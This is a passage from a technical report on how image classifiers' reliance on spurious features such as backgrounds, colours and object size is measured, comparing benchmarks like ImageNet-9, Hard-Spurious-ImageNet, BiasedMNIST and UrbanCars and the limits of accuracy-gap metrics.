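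The SigLIP row describes an encoder that Kuhn's group trained with that objective, and the released SigLIP models might score differently.

### Why the new scores don't continue the old ones

The BG-gap of about 11 points that Kuhn's group measured in 2026 is not directly comparable with the 2020 results for ResNet-50, which were 14.3 points after training on ImageNet-9L and 6.0 points after training on the full ImageNet. In 2020, Xiao's group tested networks in which every layer had learned to classify images. Kuhn's group froze each encoder and trained only a *linear classifier* on top, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results for each class.

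The linear classifier learned its weights from the ORIGINAL training images, where the background helps predict the class. If the frozen features describe both the object and the background, the classifier will probably use both. Its BG-gap then depends on its training images as well as on the encoder.

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) shows how much those images can matter. A linear classifier trained on a frozen CLIP encoder had a worst-group accuracy of 61.6% on Waterbirds when bird and background matched in 95% of its training images, and 24.5% when they matched in all of them. For SigLIP 2, a newer relative of SigLIP, the figures were 67.4% and 21.9%. Each encoder stayed the same, so the drop came entirely from the classifier's training data.

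Zaazou and Thomas also found signs that such encoders represent backgrounds strongly. They pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared the features of each composite with the sum of the features of its two parts, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. For encoders of the same size, the average score was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and between 0.72 and 0.75 for networks trained on labelled ImageNet images. When a background adds its own part to the features, a linear classifier can easily pick it out, but the score doesn't measure whether the classifier does so.

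Comparisons within one study avoid this problem. Kuhn's three encoders had the same kind of classifier and the same training images, so the differences between their scores reflect the encoders. Measuring a trend since 2020 would require testing old and new encoders in the same way, either all frozen or all trained end to end.

Piekarek (2025) describes *ImageNet-BG*, a newer set of 434,121 test images, including unaltered ones. The images are sorted by type of background and by the quality of the edit, from "bad" to "very good", so a tester can check whether a drop in accuracy persists when only the best edits are used.

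### COCO-on-Places

ImageNet-9 uses the correlations between object and background already present in ImageNet. COCO-on-Places adds artificial correlations, as BiasedMNIST does, but with real photographs. It consists of objects cut out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and pasted onto scenes from Places, a collection of landscapes and interiors. In training, each of the nine classes mostly appears on its own kind of background, such as trees for birds and balloons for buses. There are 7,200 training images and 900 test images.

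The dataset has three test sets. The first pairs objects with their usual backgrounds from training. The second uses backgrounds that never appeared in training. The third puts backgrounds from training behind objects they were not correlated with. In their paper on OccamNets, Shrestha and colleagues tested ResNet-18 and their own OccamResNet on all three, with and without the debiasing method PGI.

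| Network | Biased backgrounds | Unseen backgrounds | Seen but unbiased backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard training | 84.9% | 53.2% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 with PGI | 77.5% | 52.8% | 42.7% |
| OccamResNet | 84.0% | 55.8% | 43.4% |
| OccamResNet with PGI | 82.8% | 55.3% | 43.6% |

With standard training, accuracy fell by 31.7 points on unseen backgrounds. The network could no longer use the planted cue, but the scenery was also unfamiliar, and this test can't separate the two effects. Accuracy was another 17.6 points lower on the seen but unbiased backgrounds, which unfamiliarity can't explain. The network had probably learned to associate these backgrounds with other classes, so they were more likely than new backgrounds to lead it to a wrong answer.

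PGI changed the first and last columns by about seven points each, in opposite directions, and barely changed accuracy on unseen backgrounds. It seems to have weakened the planted association without making ResNet-18 better at recognising objects against new backgrounds. OccamResNet improved on both kinds of changed background and lost less than a point on the biased ones. A single test set with random backgrounds would not have shown this difference between PGI and OccamResNet.

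As with other planted correlations, balloons behind buses say little about how strongly a network trained on natural photographs would rely on roads.

### Objects of different sizes and positions

In ImageNet, the object is usually near the centre and its bounding box fills about half of the image. A test that keeps objects at their original size and position therefore measures reliance on the background under conditions that favour the classifier. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) built Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to vary object size, position and background together.

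They cut out the rectangle inside the bounding box and used a neural network to fill the hole. They then shrank the rectangle to one of three sizes and pasted it in either the centre or the top right corner. The background was either the original photograph or a random one. This makes 12 groups, each with 50 test images per ImageNet class. The table shows the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, which was the best of the five networks they tested and scored 85.9% on unedited photographs.

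| Share of image covered by the object | Centre, original background | Centre, random background | Corner, original background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 79.8% | 67.4% | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 9/64 | 74.4% | 50.8% | 70.1% | 46.5% |
| 1/16 | 59.6% | 20.2% | 50.1% | 15.0% |

For objects in the centre, replacing the original background with a random one lowered scores by 12.4 points at the largest size, 23.6 at the middle size and 39.5 at the smallest. Moving the object to the corner had a smaller effect, lowering scores by between 4 and 7 points at each size when backgrounds were random.

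Small objects are harder to recognise on any background because they cover fewer pixels, but that can't account for the widening difference, since object size is the same for both backgrounds. The smallest objects could also still be recognised. After Fatima and colleagues trained ResNet-50 further on equal numbers of images from all 12 groups, its accuracy on the smallest centred objects with random backgrounds was 54.6%, compared with 11.8% for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in their main comparison.

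A second version pairs objects with especially misleading backgrounds. Fatima's group removed the objects from photographs and looked for classes that ConvNeXt-Base still recognised, such as snorkel, volleyball and bobsled. They combined these backgrounds with objects from classes that the model seldom recognised from the background alone, mostly dog breeds. At the largest size, ConvNeXt-Base scored 45.4% with the object in the centre and 17.0% with it in the corner. It scored 83.2% and 79.8% on the same objects with their original backgrounds, so the objects were not unusually hard to recognise.

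Hard-Spurious-ImageNet also complicates the finding that more accurate networks depend less on backgrounds. Fatima's group compared a ResNet-50 trained without data augmentation with one trained on images that had been cropped, blended and partly erased. Augmentation raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. But for the largest objects in the corner, it lowered accuracy on random backgrounds from 46.6% to 36.4%, and the accuracy lost by changing the background rose from 17.6 points to 31.8.

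The differences between scores on original and random backgrounds are not BG-gaps. The original background comes from the same photograph as the object, so it may match in lighting and detail as well as in class. Any object the annotators missed also stays in the background, where it can point to the right class or a wrong one. But a rectangular cut-out keeps a strip of its old background, which could help a network even when the rest of the image is random.

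How the object is cut out affects the scores considerably. With outlines from an automatic segmentation model instead of rectangles, ConvNeXt-Base scored 67.8% on the largest centred objects with their original backgrounds and 42.9% with random ones. The drop from changing the background was 24.9 points, double the 12.4 points with rectangles. Fatima and colleagues attribute the lower accuracies to poor outlines of small and thin objects, so they preferred rectangles. Outlines also remove the strip of original background that rectangles keep around the object, which may have contributed. Either way, dependence on the background can't be compared across datasets that cut out their objects differently.

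### When using the background is reasonable

Using the background is not always a mistake, even though it is called a spurious feature. Xiao and colleagues point out that people also use context, and that the background may be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted. They still think their models rely on it more than people do, because people can recognise the object in most ImageNet photographs. This is plausible, but they did not test people on the edited images.

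The paper's own counts support using the background. In ordinary test photographs, the background misled the network trained on ORIGINAL in about 3% of cases, while the network seemed to need it in up to 35%. Even if the second figure is much too high, the background helped far more often than it did harm. The small objects in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet also suggest that classifiers should use the background. When a fish covers a sixteenth of the image, the water around it is useful evidence, and a classifier that ignored it would lose information that a person would probably use.

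This argument holds only while objects keep appearing in their usual surroundings. In MIXED-RAND, any object is equally likely to appear on any background, which is true of few real applications. A wildlife camera moved to a new forest, or a hospital that buys a different scanner, falls between these two cases. Zaazou and Thomas deliberately give up some of their encoders' ability to recognise backgrounds. They consider this worthwhile in medical imaging, where a network may otherwise associate a disease with a particular scanner. The same trade-off could make a classifier worse at sorting holiday photographs.

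## When does the gap misstate a model's dependence on one feature?

On the 5×5 version of BiasedMNIST, OccamResNet has a smaller group gap for digit colour than ResNet-18. Shrestha and colleagues take this as a sign that OccamResNet exploits colour somewhat less. But OccamResNet is also far more accurate overall, and that alone limits how large its gap can be.

### The ceiling on the gap

The limits on the gap calculated earlier were 70.2 points for ResNet-18 and 38.9 points for OccamResNet. Even if OccamResNet had recognised every digit that appeared in its usual colour, its gap for colour would still have been smaller than ResNet-18's.

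One way to allow for this is to express each gap as a share of its maximum. Another is to compare log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is a group's accuracy. On this scale, a rise from 95% to 97.5% is much larger than a rise from 50% to 52.5%, because it halves the errors. Shrestha's group reports only the accuracies, so the last two columns below were calculated from them for this report.

| Bias variable | Network | Gap in points | Share of largest possible gap | Difference in log-odds |
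|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit size | ResNet-18 | 55.9 | 80% | 2.70 |
| | OccamResNet | 32.9 | 85% | 2.39 |
| Digit colour | ResNet-18 | 46.4 | 66% | 2.04 |
| | OccamResNet | 34.8 | 89% | 2.79 |
| Texture | ResNet-18 | 43.7 | 62% | 1.89 |
| | OccamResNet | 18.5 | 48% | 0.95 |
| Letter | ResNet-18 | 11.0 | 16% | 0.46 |
| | OccamResNet | −0.4 | −1% | −0.02 |

For texture and letters, OccamResNet does better on all three scales. For colour, it does better in points but worse on the other two scales. For size, it does worse only when measured as a share of the maximum. We can therefore conclude that OccamResNet depends less on colour only if we measure in points.

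There is some theoretical reason to distrust plain differences in accuracy. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, derive a formula for the error of the worst group in a simplified setting:

error = Φ(S/2 − C/2).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve. S grows as the classifier's weights line up with the spurious feature, and C grows as they line up with the core feature. S has the opposite sign for groups that the spurious feature helps. With S = 1 and C = 1, accuracy is 84.1% for those groups and 50.0% for the others, a gap of 34.1 points. With S = 1 and C = 4, the accuracies are 99.4% and 93.3%, a gap of 6.1 points. The gap shrinks because the classifier has become better at using the core feature, even though its use of the spurious feature hasn't changed.

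In this setting, converting each accuracy back through the normal curve before subtracting (the probit scale) recovers S in both cases. For the BiasedMNIST accuracies, the gap on this scale rises from 1.25 to 1.49 for colour and falls from 1.62 to 1.31 for size, as it does in log-odds. But the formula wasn't designed for ten digits and six bias variables, so it isn't a strong reason to use the probit scale there.

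The evidence from trained models is also mixed. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of six datasets and plotted minority accuracy against majority accuracy. The points lay close to a straight line on the probit scale when the groups were unrelated to the label, and still formed a curve when there was a spurious correlation.

A network that guesses at random scores about 10% on both the majority and minority groups, so it has no gap. A gap near zero is therefore a good sign only if the network can recognise digits.

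### Unfamiliar images or a cue for the label?

With p_bias at 0.95, about 250 of the 5,000 training images of a 1 have an unusual size, or roughly 28 for each of the nine other sizes. A network could learn to recognise a 1 at its usual size but not at others, without treating size as evidence for any digit. Its output would still depend on size, because resizing the digit would change the answer. The gap can't distinguish this failure from the use of size as a cue for the label.

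The difference matters for choosing a remedy. A larger training set with the same p_bias would contain more 1s of each unusual size, which should help a network that misclassifies them because it saw too few in training. But size would still predict the label just as well, so a network that uses size as a cue might improve much less.

A network's wrong answers help show whether it uses size as a cue to the label or simply can't recognize the digit. Suppose a 1 has the size usually paired with 4. A network that uses size as a cue will tend to answer 4, while one that can't recognize the digit may answer 7 or spread its errors across several digits. If size has no influence on which wrong answer a network gives, about one ninth of its errors on unpaired sizes should name the digit paired with that size. For ResNet-18, which misclassifies 68.7% of these images, that would be 7.6% of the images.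 A much larger share would suggest that the network uses size as a cue.

Sometimes minority accuracy alone is enough to show that a model depends on a feature. Unfamiliar images might leave a network guessing, which would give about 10% accuracy, but they can't explain a score as low as RUBi's 1.2% on images with mismatched shape colours.

Lynch and colleagues found that, on the hard version of Spawrious, their dataset of generated dog photographs, their network most often mistook dachshunds for Labradors. The test dachshunds stood on snow, the usual background for Labradors in training. The classes were balanced, so a general preference for common breeds can't explain the errors, but a resemblance between the breeds might. The easy version could help check this, because its test dachshunds also stand on snow, but its training images usually show corgis on snow instead of Labradors. If the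 network then mistook the dachshunds for corgis instead, resemblance would be an unlikely explanation.

Comparing several networks also helps. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) attributes mistakes that networks share to spurious correlations or wrong labels. Its examples include planes over the sea classified as ships and birds against blue sky classified as planes. They also include dogs with pointed ears classified as cats, which shows that shared mistakes can come from the animal's own shape. When networks disagree about an image, the paper suggests that the image lacks the features and correlations they usually learn.

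With two classes, only one wrong answer is possible, so the experimenter needs another comparison. In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) trained networks to distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma, in tissue images from several medical centres. They trained one network without any images from a centre called Asterand, and another with Asterand's squamous images but not its adenocarcinoma images.

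| Asterand images in training | Errors on Asterand adenocarcinomas | Errors on Asterand squamous carcinomas |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 256 | 149 of 257 |
| Squamous only | 198 of 256 | 2 of 257 |

Neither network was trained on adenocarcinomas from Asterand, so unfamiliarity can't explain why the second made four times as many errors on them. The second network had probably learned to associate the centre's staining or scanning with squamous carcinoma. Adding squamous images also made that cancer more common in training, which could account for part of the increase in errors. Testing both networks on adenocarcinomas from the other centres would show how much.

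Kheiri and colleagues combine the rise in errors for the missing cancer and the fall for the included one into a score with a maximum of 2. In this example it is 1.15. Over five runs with the same type of network and the same centre, it averaged 1.01 when one cancer was missing and 0.13 when the other was. In the low-scoring case, this score also had a ceiling, 0.47, because the networks trained without Asterand already misclassified 63% of the cancer that would be left out and only 10% of the other.

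Even the pattern of wrong answers doesn't prove that a network relies on a feature. If nearly all the digits it has seen at a certain size are 4s, it may call an unclear digit of that size a 4 because that is the only shape it knows well at that size. Its errors would then match the pairing of size and digit in the training data, even though it never learned size as a separate cue.

Unequal performance can also have causes unrelated to a shortcut. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) examines a skin-disease classifier that missed acne more often in older patients. Acne patients in the training data were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the classifier's internal features encoded age. The researchers trained many versions that encoded age to different degrees, but found no significant link between how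 strongly a version encoded age and how unequal its performance was. They suggest that performance may differ because a condition looks different in some patients, or because some labels or images are of lower quality.

However, the evidence against a shortcut is fairly weak. The correlation between age information and inequality was 0.18 (p = 0.07), in the direction a shortcut would produce. Brown and colleagues treated a correlation of 0.22 as evidence of a shortcut in a chest X-ray experiment.

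### Gaps that come from the mix of classes

A difference between groups can arise even when the model has no access to the feature that defines them. Liang and colleagues prove this for two classes and two groups, although they present the theorem as an explanation of why spurious correlations widen gaps. They assume that, within a class, images from the two groups have the same distribution. The image then contains no trace of the group beyond what the class reveals, and the accuracy gap is

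|P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)| × |TPR − TNR|.

Y is the class and Z is the group. TPR and TNR are the model's accuracies on class 1 and class 0. Accuracy in each group is the average of TPR and TNR, weighted by each class's share of that group. Subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's gives the formula.

Network B from the earlier example illustrates the theorem. It recognised 98% of 0s and 60% of 1s, whatever their colour. On test data like its training set, where 90% of red digits are 0s and 90% of green digits are 1s, it would score 94.2% on red digits and 63.8% on green ones, a difference of 30.4 points, or 0.8 × 38. Someone who compared the two scores would wrongly suspect a colour bias.

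BiasedMNIST largely avoids this problem because every digit makes up about the same share of both groups. In comparisons between hospitals, sexes or age groups, the class shares usually differ. Comparing the groups within each class would remove the effect in Liang's setting.

According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), controlling for the class is enough when only the mix of classes differs between groups, but some other differences require controlling for the content of the input. If the link between input and label itself varies between groups, neither control is enough on its own. Even the best possible predictor for each group may then be more accurate for one group than for the other.

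*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) shows why checking within classes is useful. Across subgroups, accuracy ranged from 61% to 92%, and the share of cases that were positive ranged from 8% to 61%. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases detected, doesn't depend on how common those cases are, yet it ranged from 10% to 98%. The mix of classes therefore can't explain all the differences, though low sensitivity doesn't show that a model used a shortcut.

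### What removing a feature does to each group

If the gap measured only dependence on a feature, removing that feature should close it without disturbing anything else. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removal can have much less even effects. (This is Percy Liang, not the Weixin Liang of the theorem above.)

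A simple case is a linear model with three core features, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The true target is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = z₃ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Among all models that fit this example, training selects the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

1. Without s, the model learns y = 2z₁ and ignores the other two features.
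2. With s, it learns y = z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2.
3. Replacing s with its definition turns this into y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The model that uses s is perfectly accurate on z₂, which never varied in training, but less accurate on z₃ than the model without s. Removing s therefore hurts groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps those whose members differ mainly in z₃. Khani and Liang also prove that knowing how s and y are related in the training and test data isn't enough to predict whether removing s will help, even if s and y are independent.

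They found similar effects in small neural networks. One network predicted from CelebA photographs whether a person was wearing lipstick, and also received a separate input indicating whether the person wore earrings. The third column of results shows how often the network was right whichever value this input took.

| Group | Share of images | With earrings input | Right for both values of the input | Trained without the input |
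|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 58.7% | 82.0% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 76.4% | 84.1% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 66.7% | 82.5% |

Removing the input lowered overall accuracy by one point, but accuracy rose by 25.8 points for people with only earrings and fell by 10.9 points for people with both.

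These figures also show that the group gap can be too small or too large for the same network, depending on how we weight the groups. If we combine the first two groups as the majority, changing the earrings input lowers their accuracy from 87.6% to 62.8%, or 24.8 points. The group gap, calculated from the second column, is only 12.9 points. It is smaller because the groups contain different people, and most of the minority wear lipstick while most of the majority don't. If all four groups count equally, the gap is about 34 points, while the effect of changing the input is about 23.

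In another experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, which matched in 90% of cases. The network had to name the left digit, and a separate input gave it the label of the right digit. The gap between matching and non-matching pairs was 43.2 points with this input and 30.7 without it. The remaining gap may come from the right digit itself, which was still visible in the image. A gap between groups defined by a feature therefore includes the effects of everything correlated with that feature.

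### Dependence that leaves no gap

In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) looked for influences that don't show up in accuracy. They used an image generator to alter one property of a face at a time and measured how a glasses detector's score changed. Altering the eyebrows, the expression or the sunlight lowered the score but only sometimes changed the answer. They call an irrelevant property spurious if altering it can move the score by more than a set threshold, and they found such properties in models with high accuracy. The generator can't separate properties perfectly, however, so an edit to the eyebrows may also change something nearby.

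The gap is most likely to miss this kind of dependence in accurate networks. In Park's formula, with S = 1 and C = 8, both groups are more than 99.9% accurate and the gap is about 0.02 points, even though the spurious feature has the same weight as in the earlier examples, where the gaps were 34.1 and 6.1 points. The feature could affect answers again if the images became blurred or the digits harder to read.

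The gap also misses effects of colour that don't depend on how colours are paired with digits. Suppose a network recognises every digit except green ones, which it always gets wrong. Green digits make up a tenth of both the majority and the minority group, so the network scores 90% on each and has no gap. Yet recolouring a green digit would always change the network's answer.

### Sampling error

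OccamResNet's gap for letters is −0.4 points, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −3.5 to 2.7 points, mostly because the majority group is so small. The model could therefore be ignoring the letters or depending on them slightly.

The published accuracies are averages over five training runs, but averaging doesn't remove this noise if every run uses the same test images. If the majority group happens to contain unusually messy digits, all five networks will be more likely to misclassify them. Averaging does reduce the noise from images that some networks get right and others get wrong. The margin for the average should therefore lie between about 1.4 points, if the images are equally hard and the networks err independently, and 3.1 points, if the networks all misclassify the same images.

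Results can vary more between trained models or more between test samples. In their X-ray experiments, Brown and colleagues found more variation between models than between samples of test patients, but they had more than 17,000 test images. They also warn that small subgroups can make a test for shortcuts misleading.

The rescaled comparisons are also noisy. If we treat the two networks' results as separate samples, the 0.75 rise in log-odds for colour has a margin of about 0.37. The 0.32 fall for size has a margin of about 0.34, so even its direction is uncertain. A test set with 5,000 images in each group would shrink the margin for a gap at 65% accuracy from 3.1 to 1.9 points without increasing the total number of images.

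### Variables that nobody has labelled

A gap can be calculated only for variables that someone has labelled, and a model trained on natural images may depend on unlabelled ones. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* reports larger performance gaps between subgroups found automatically than between the usual ones. Searching many subgroups will also turn up some large gaps by chance, so any gaps found this way need to be checked on new data.

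Mistakes in group labels make the gap look smaller. Suppose a tenth of the images truly belong to the minority group, and annotators put 5% of each group in the wrong one. Because the majority is so much larger, its misplaced images would make up nearly a third of the labelled minority group, and the measured gap would be only about two thirds of the true one.

### Comparing variables within one network

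The gap is still useful for comparing bias variables within a single network. It takes little computation and is easy to interpret as a number of percentage points.

Most of the problems with scale also disappear, because every variable has the same overall accuracy and, in BiasedMNIST, a majority group of about the same size. A larger gap therefore always means higher majority accuracy and lower minority accuracy, so the variables rank in the same order whether the gap is measured in percentage points, log-odds or probits.

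For ResNet-18, this puts digit size clearly above colour, and both far above letters. The gaps for letters and letter colour, 11.0 and 9.8 points, are too close to rank. For OccamResNet, the gap is slightly larger for colour than for size, 34.8 points against 32.9, but that difference is also within the sampling error.

The ranking doesn't show why a variable ranks high. ResNet-18's large gap for size could arise partly because some digits rarely appeared at certain sizes in training. Its gap for letters is less likely to have that cause, because a letter beside the digit doesn't change how the digit looks.

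## What happens to the gap when several spurious features act at once?

Every BiasedMNIST image contains all six bias variables, and the effect of one may depend on which digits the others are associated with. Ranking the variables by their gaps ignores these possible interactions. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with only two spurious features, which makes such interactions easier to see.

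Each image shows a car in front of a scene, with a smaller object to its right. The classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. City cars usually appear on streets beside things like stop signs, and country cars on forest or desert roads beside a cow, horse or sheep. The background and object each match the car's class in 95% of training images, independently of each other. So of the 8,000 training images, both match in 7,220, only the background conflicts in 380, only the object conflicts in another 380, and both conflict in 20. The four combinations are equally common in the test set.

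Li and colleagues measure three gaps, each calculated by subtracting in-distribution accuracy from accuracy on one group of images. In-distribution accuracy weights each group by its share of the training set. The background gap uses images where only the background conflicts, the object gap uses images where only the object conflicts, and the combined gap uses images where both conflict. A negative gap means a loss of accuracy. Unlike the group gap in BiasedMNIST, the background gap leaves out images with a conflicting object.

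In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) rebuilt UrbanCars and trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on it. Standard training gave an in-distribution accuracy of 98.5%. The accuracies below follow from that figure and the three gaps.

| Test images | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both features match | 99.6% | |
| Only the background conflicts | 90.2% | −8.3 |
| Only the object conflicts | 88.4% | −10.1 |
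| Both conflict | 37.1% | −61.4 |

The two single-feature gaps add up to −18.4 points, less than a third of the combined gap, so testing one feature at a time would miss most of the failure. In log-odds, however, the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, which would predict an accuracy of about 20% when both features conflict with the class, rather than the actual 37.1%. The network starts with so much evidence for the right class that one misleading feature causes few errors, while two together cause many.

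The sizes of the gaps also depend on the training procedure. In *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li's group found gaps of −15.3, −11.2 and −69.2 points with the same architecture. According to the paper's supplement, they trained for 300 passes through the data and kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. Alavi trained for 100 passes and kept the last version.

Alavi also replaced the background alone, which changed 22.9% of the network's predictions, and the object alone, which changed 18.0%. The UrbanCars table doesn't identify the images used, but the matching Waterbirds figures come from test images, so these probably come from the balanced test set. Fewer predictions would change on images like the training data, where the object usually supports the right answer.

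Many of the swaps must also have kept the same type of background, such as replacing one street with another. If every swap had changed the type, at least 30% of predictions would have changed, given the accuracies above. In the Waterbirds experiments, the type of the new background is random, so about half of the swaps don't change the type. If the same holds for UrbanCars, switching to the opposite type would change between 30% and 46% of predictions.

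### The Whac-a-Mole effect

Li and colleagues gave debiasing methods labels for only one of the two features. The methods shrank the gap for the labelled feature but widened it for the other. They named this effect after Whac-a-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. In the table, "subsampling" means training on equally many images from every labelled group, and the last column is calculated from their figures.

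| Method | Labelled feature | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Accuracy when both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 39.5% |
| Subsampling | background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 | 56.8% |
| Group DRO | object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 40.8% |
| Subsampling | object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 | 30.7% |

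The name doesn't fully fit the results in the last column, which shows accuracy on images where both features are misleading. Four methods were tested with each of the two labels, and all eight combinations were more accurate on these images than standard training. The methods did worse than standard training on images with only one misleading feature.

Methods that infer the spurious feature without labels had the same difficulty. Just Train Twice gives extra weight to images that a briefly trained network gets wrong. After one pass through the data, that network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6% of the time. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Choosing the images with the one-pass network narrowed the background gap to −8.1 points but widened the object gap to −13.3, while choosing them with the two-pass network widened the background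 gap to −23.3 and narrowed the object gap to −5.3.

CutMix, which trains on images patched together from two others, widened the background gap to −45.0 points and cut accuracy to about 10% on images where both features conflict.

The effect is less certain in natural photographs. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and Li's group found that adding one to any photograph makes classifiers more likely to predict "carton". Training on images with altered textures made ResNet-50 less dependent on texture, but it also made the watermark raise carton accuracy by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so this six-point difference amounts to three photographs.

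### Adding up the evidence

Alavi explains the effect with a linear model of a two-class task. Each feature has a *salience*, s, which measures how strongly it pushes the classifier towards a class. If a feature matches the label in a share ρ of training images, its salience is

s = ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)).

A feature that training has randomised, for example by giving every image a random background, has no salience. For the rest, the margin of an image is

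M = core salience + saliences of matching features − saliences of conflicting features,

and the classifier is right exactly when M is above zero.

Suppose the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, as in UrbanCars, and the core feature matches it 90% of the time. Their saliences are then 2.94, 2.94 and 2.20. The table gives the margin for images whose core feature points to the right class.

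| Test images | No feature randomised | Background randomised | Both randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features match | 8.09, right | 5.14, right | 2.20, right |
| Only the background conflicts | 2.20, right | 5.14, right | 2.20, right |
| Only the object conflicts | 2.20, right | −0.75, wrong | 2.20, right |
| Both conflict | −3.69, wrong | −0.75, wrong | 2.20, right |

Randomising the background lowers accuracy from 100% to 0% on images where only the object conflicts, because a matching background previously outweighed the misleading object and no other feature does. The object gap goes from about zero to −95 points, while worst-group accuracy stays at 0%.

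The object's effect on the classifier's score hasn't changed, however, since replacing a matching object with a conflicting one lowers the margin by 5.89 both before and after. The classifier's answers become more sensitive to the object, because swapping it now changes every answer in a balanced test set instead of half of them. Whether reliance on the object has increased therefore depends on whether "output" means the score or the answer.

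In general, randomising a feature j that matches the label subtracts s_j from the margin. It turns a group from right to wrong if and only if

0 < M ≤ s_j,

where M is the group's margin beforehand. In the example, M is 2.20 and s_j is 2.94. Worst-group accuracy can't fall, because in the worst group every remaining spurious feature conflicts, and randomising one of them removes evidence for the wrong answer. Every group is right once the core salience exceeds the sum of the remaining spurious saliences, so it isn't always necessary to randomise every feature.

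These results depend on several assumptions:

- The two classes are equally common, and the features are independent of one another within each class.
- The classifier is linear, and training has unlimited data and no penalty on large weights.
- Every training image has the chosen features randomised, and the edits never damage the core feature.

When the core and all remaining spurious features always match the label, Alavi derives the same rule but defines salience as the square of the feature's magnitude. In simulations where every image was edited, as assumed, 98.4% of the predicted falls in accuracy occurred, compared with about 35% when only half of the images were edited.

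*MiMu* (2025), which used images with planted backgrounds and watermarks, concludes that adding the watermark reduced the model's reliance on the background. A model trained with only the background correlation did worst, one with only the watermark correlation did best, and models with both fell in between. This differs from the formula for salience, which also implies that adding another spurious feature doesn't change how much a model uses the existing ones.

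### Tests on trained networks

Alavi tested the rule on very small photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Each image had a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. A ResNet-18 with standard training was 99.2% accurate on images like the training data and 0% accurate on the worst group. With all four features randomised, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% achievable from the animals alone.

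The experiment covered all 16 choices of features to randomise and all 16 combinations of matching and conflicting features, with five training runs for each choice. Comparing accuracy before and after randomising one more feature gives 512 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly randomised feature had matched the label and another feature still conflicted, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

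One prediction failed. Accuracy should not have changed in groups whose conflicting features had all been randomised, but it fell by 8.5 points. Alavi traces this to images in which the network misjudged the animal but had still answered correctly because of a matching spurious feature. Adding up the effects of changing one feature at a time in each image explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy across groups with several conflicting features. In this network, then, the interactions came mostly from turning a score into a right or wrong answer.

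The changes were similar but smaller on real photographs. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark conflicted with the class, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%.

Another CIFAR-10 experiment added eight spurious features. Randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the standard network's predictions, because the other seven together outweighed it. Randomising four lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on images where only some of the other four conflicted.

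### A wider gap with fewer changed answers

In one case in Alavi's UrbanCars results, two measures of reliance on the object conflict. PEEL, Alavi's method, trains on images with randomly swapped backgrounds and objects. DFR retrains the last layer on balanced groups. Just Train Twice, Group DRO and DFR used labels for both features in training or in choosing the final model.

| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Worst-group accuracy | Predictions changed by swapping background / object |
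|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 | 20.0% | 22.9% / 18.0% |
| Just Train Twice | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 | 71.2% | 14.6% / 13.7% |
| Group DRO | −6.8 | −4.3 | −10.7 | 80.5% | 8.6% / 5.4% |
| DFR | −4.8 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 86.9% | 6.8% / 3.4% |
| PEEL | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 | 94.1% | 1.0% / 0.3% |

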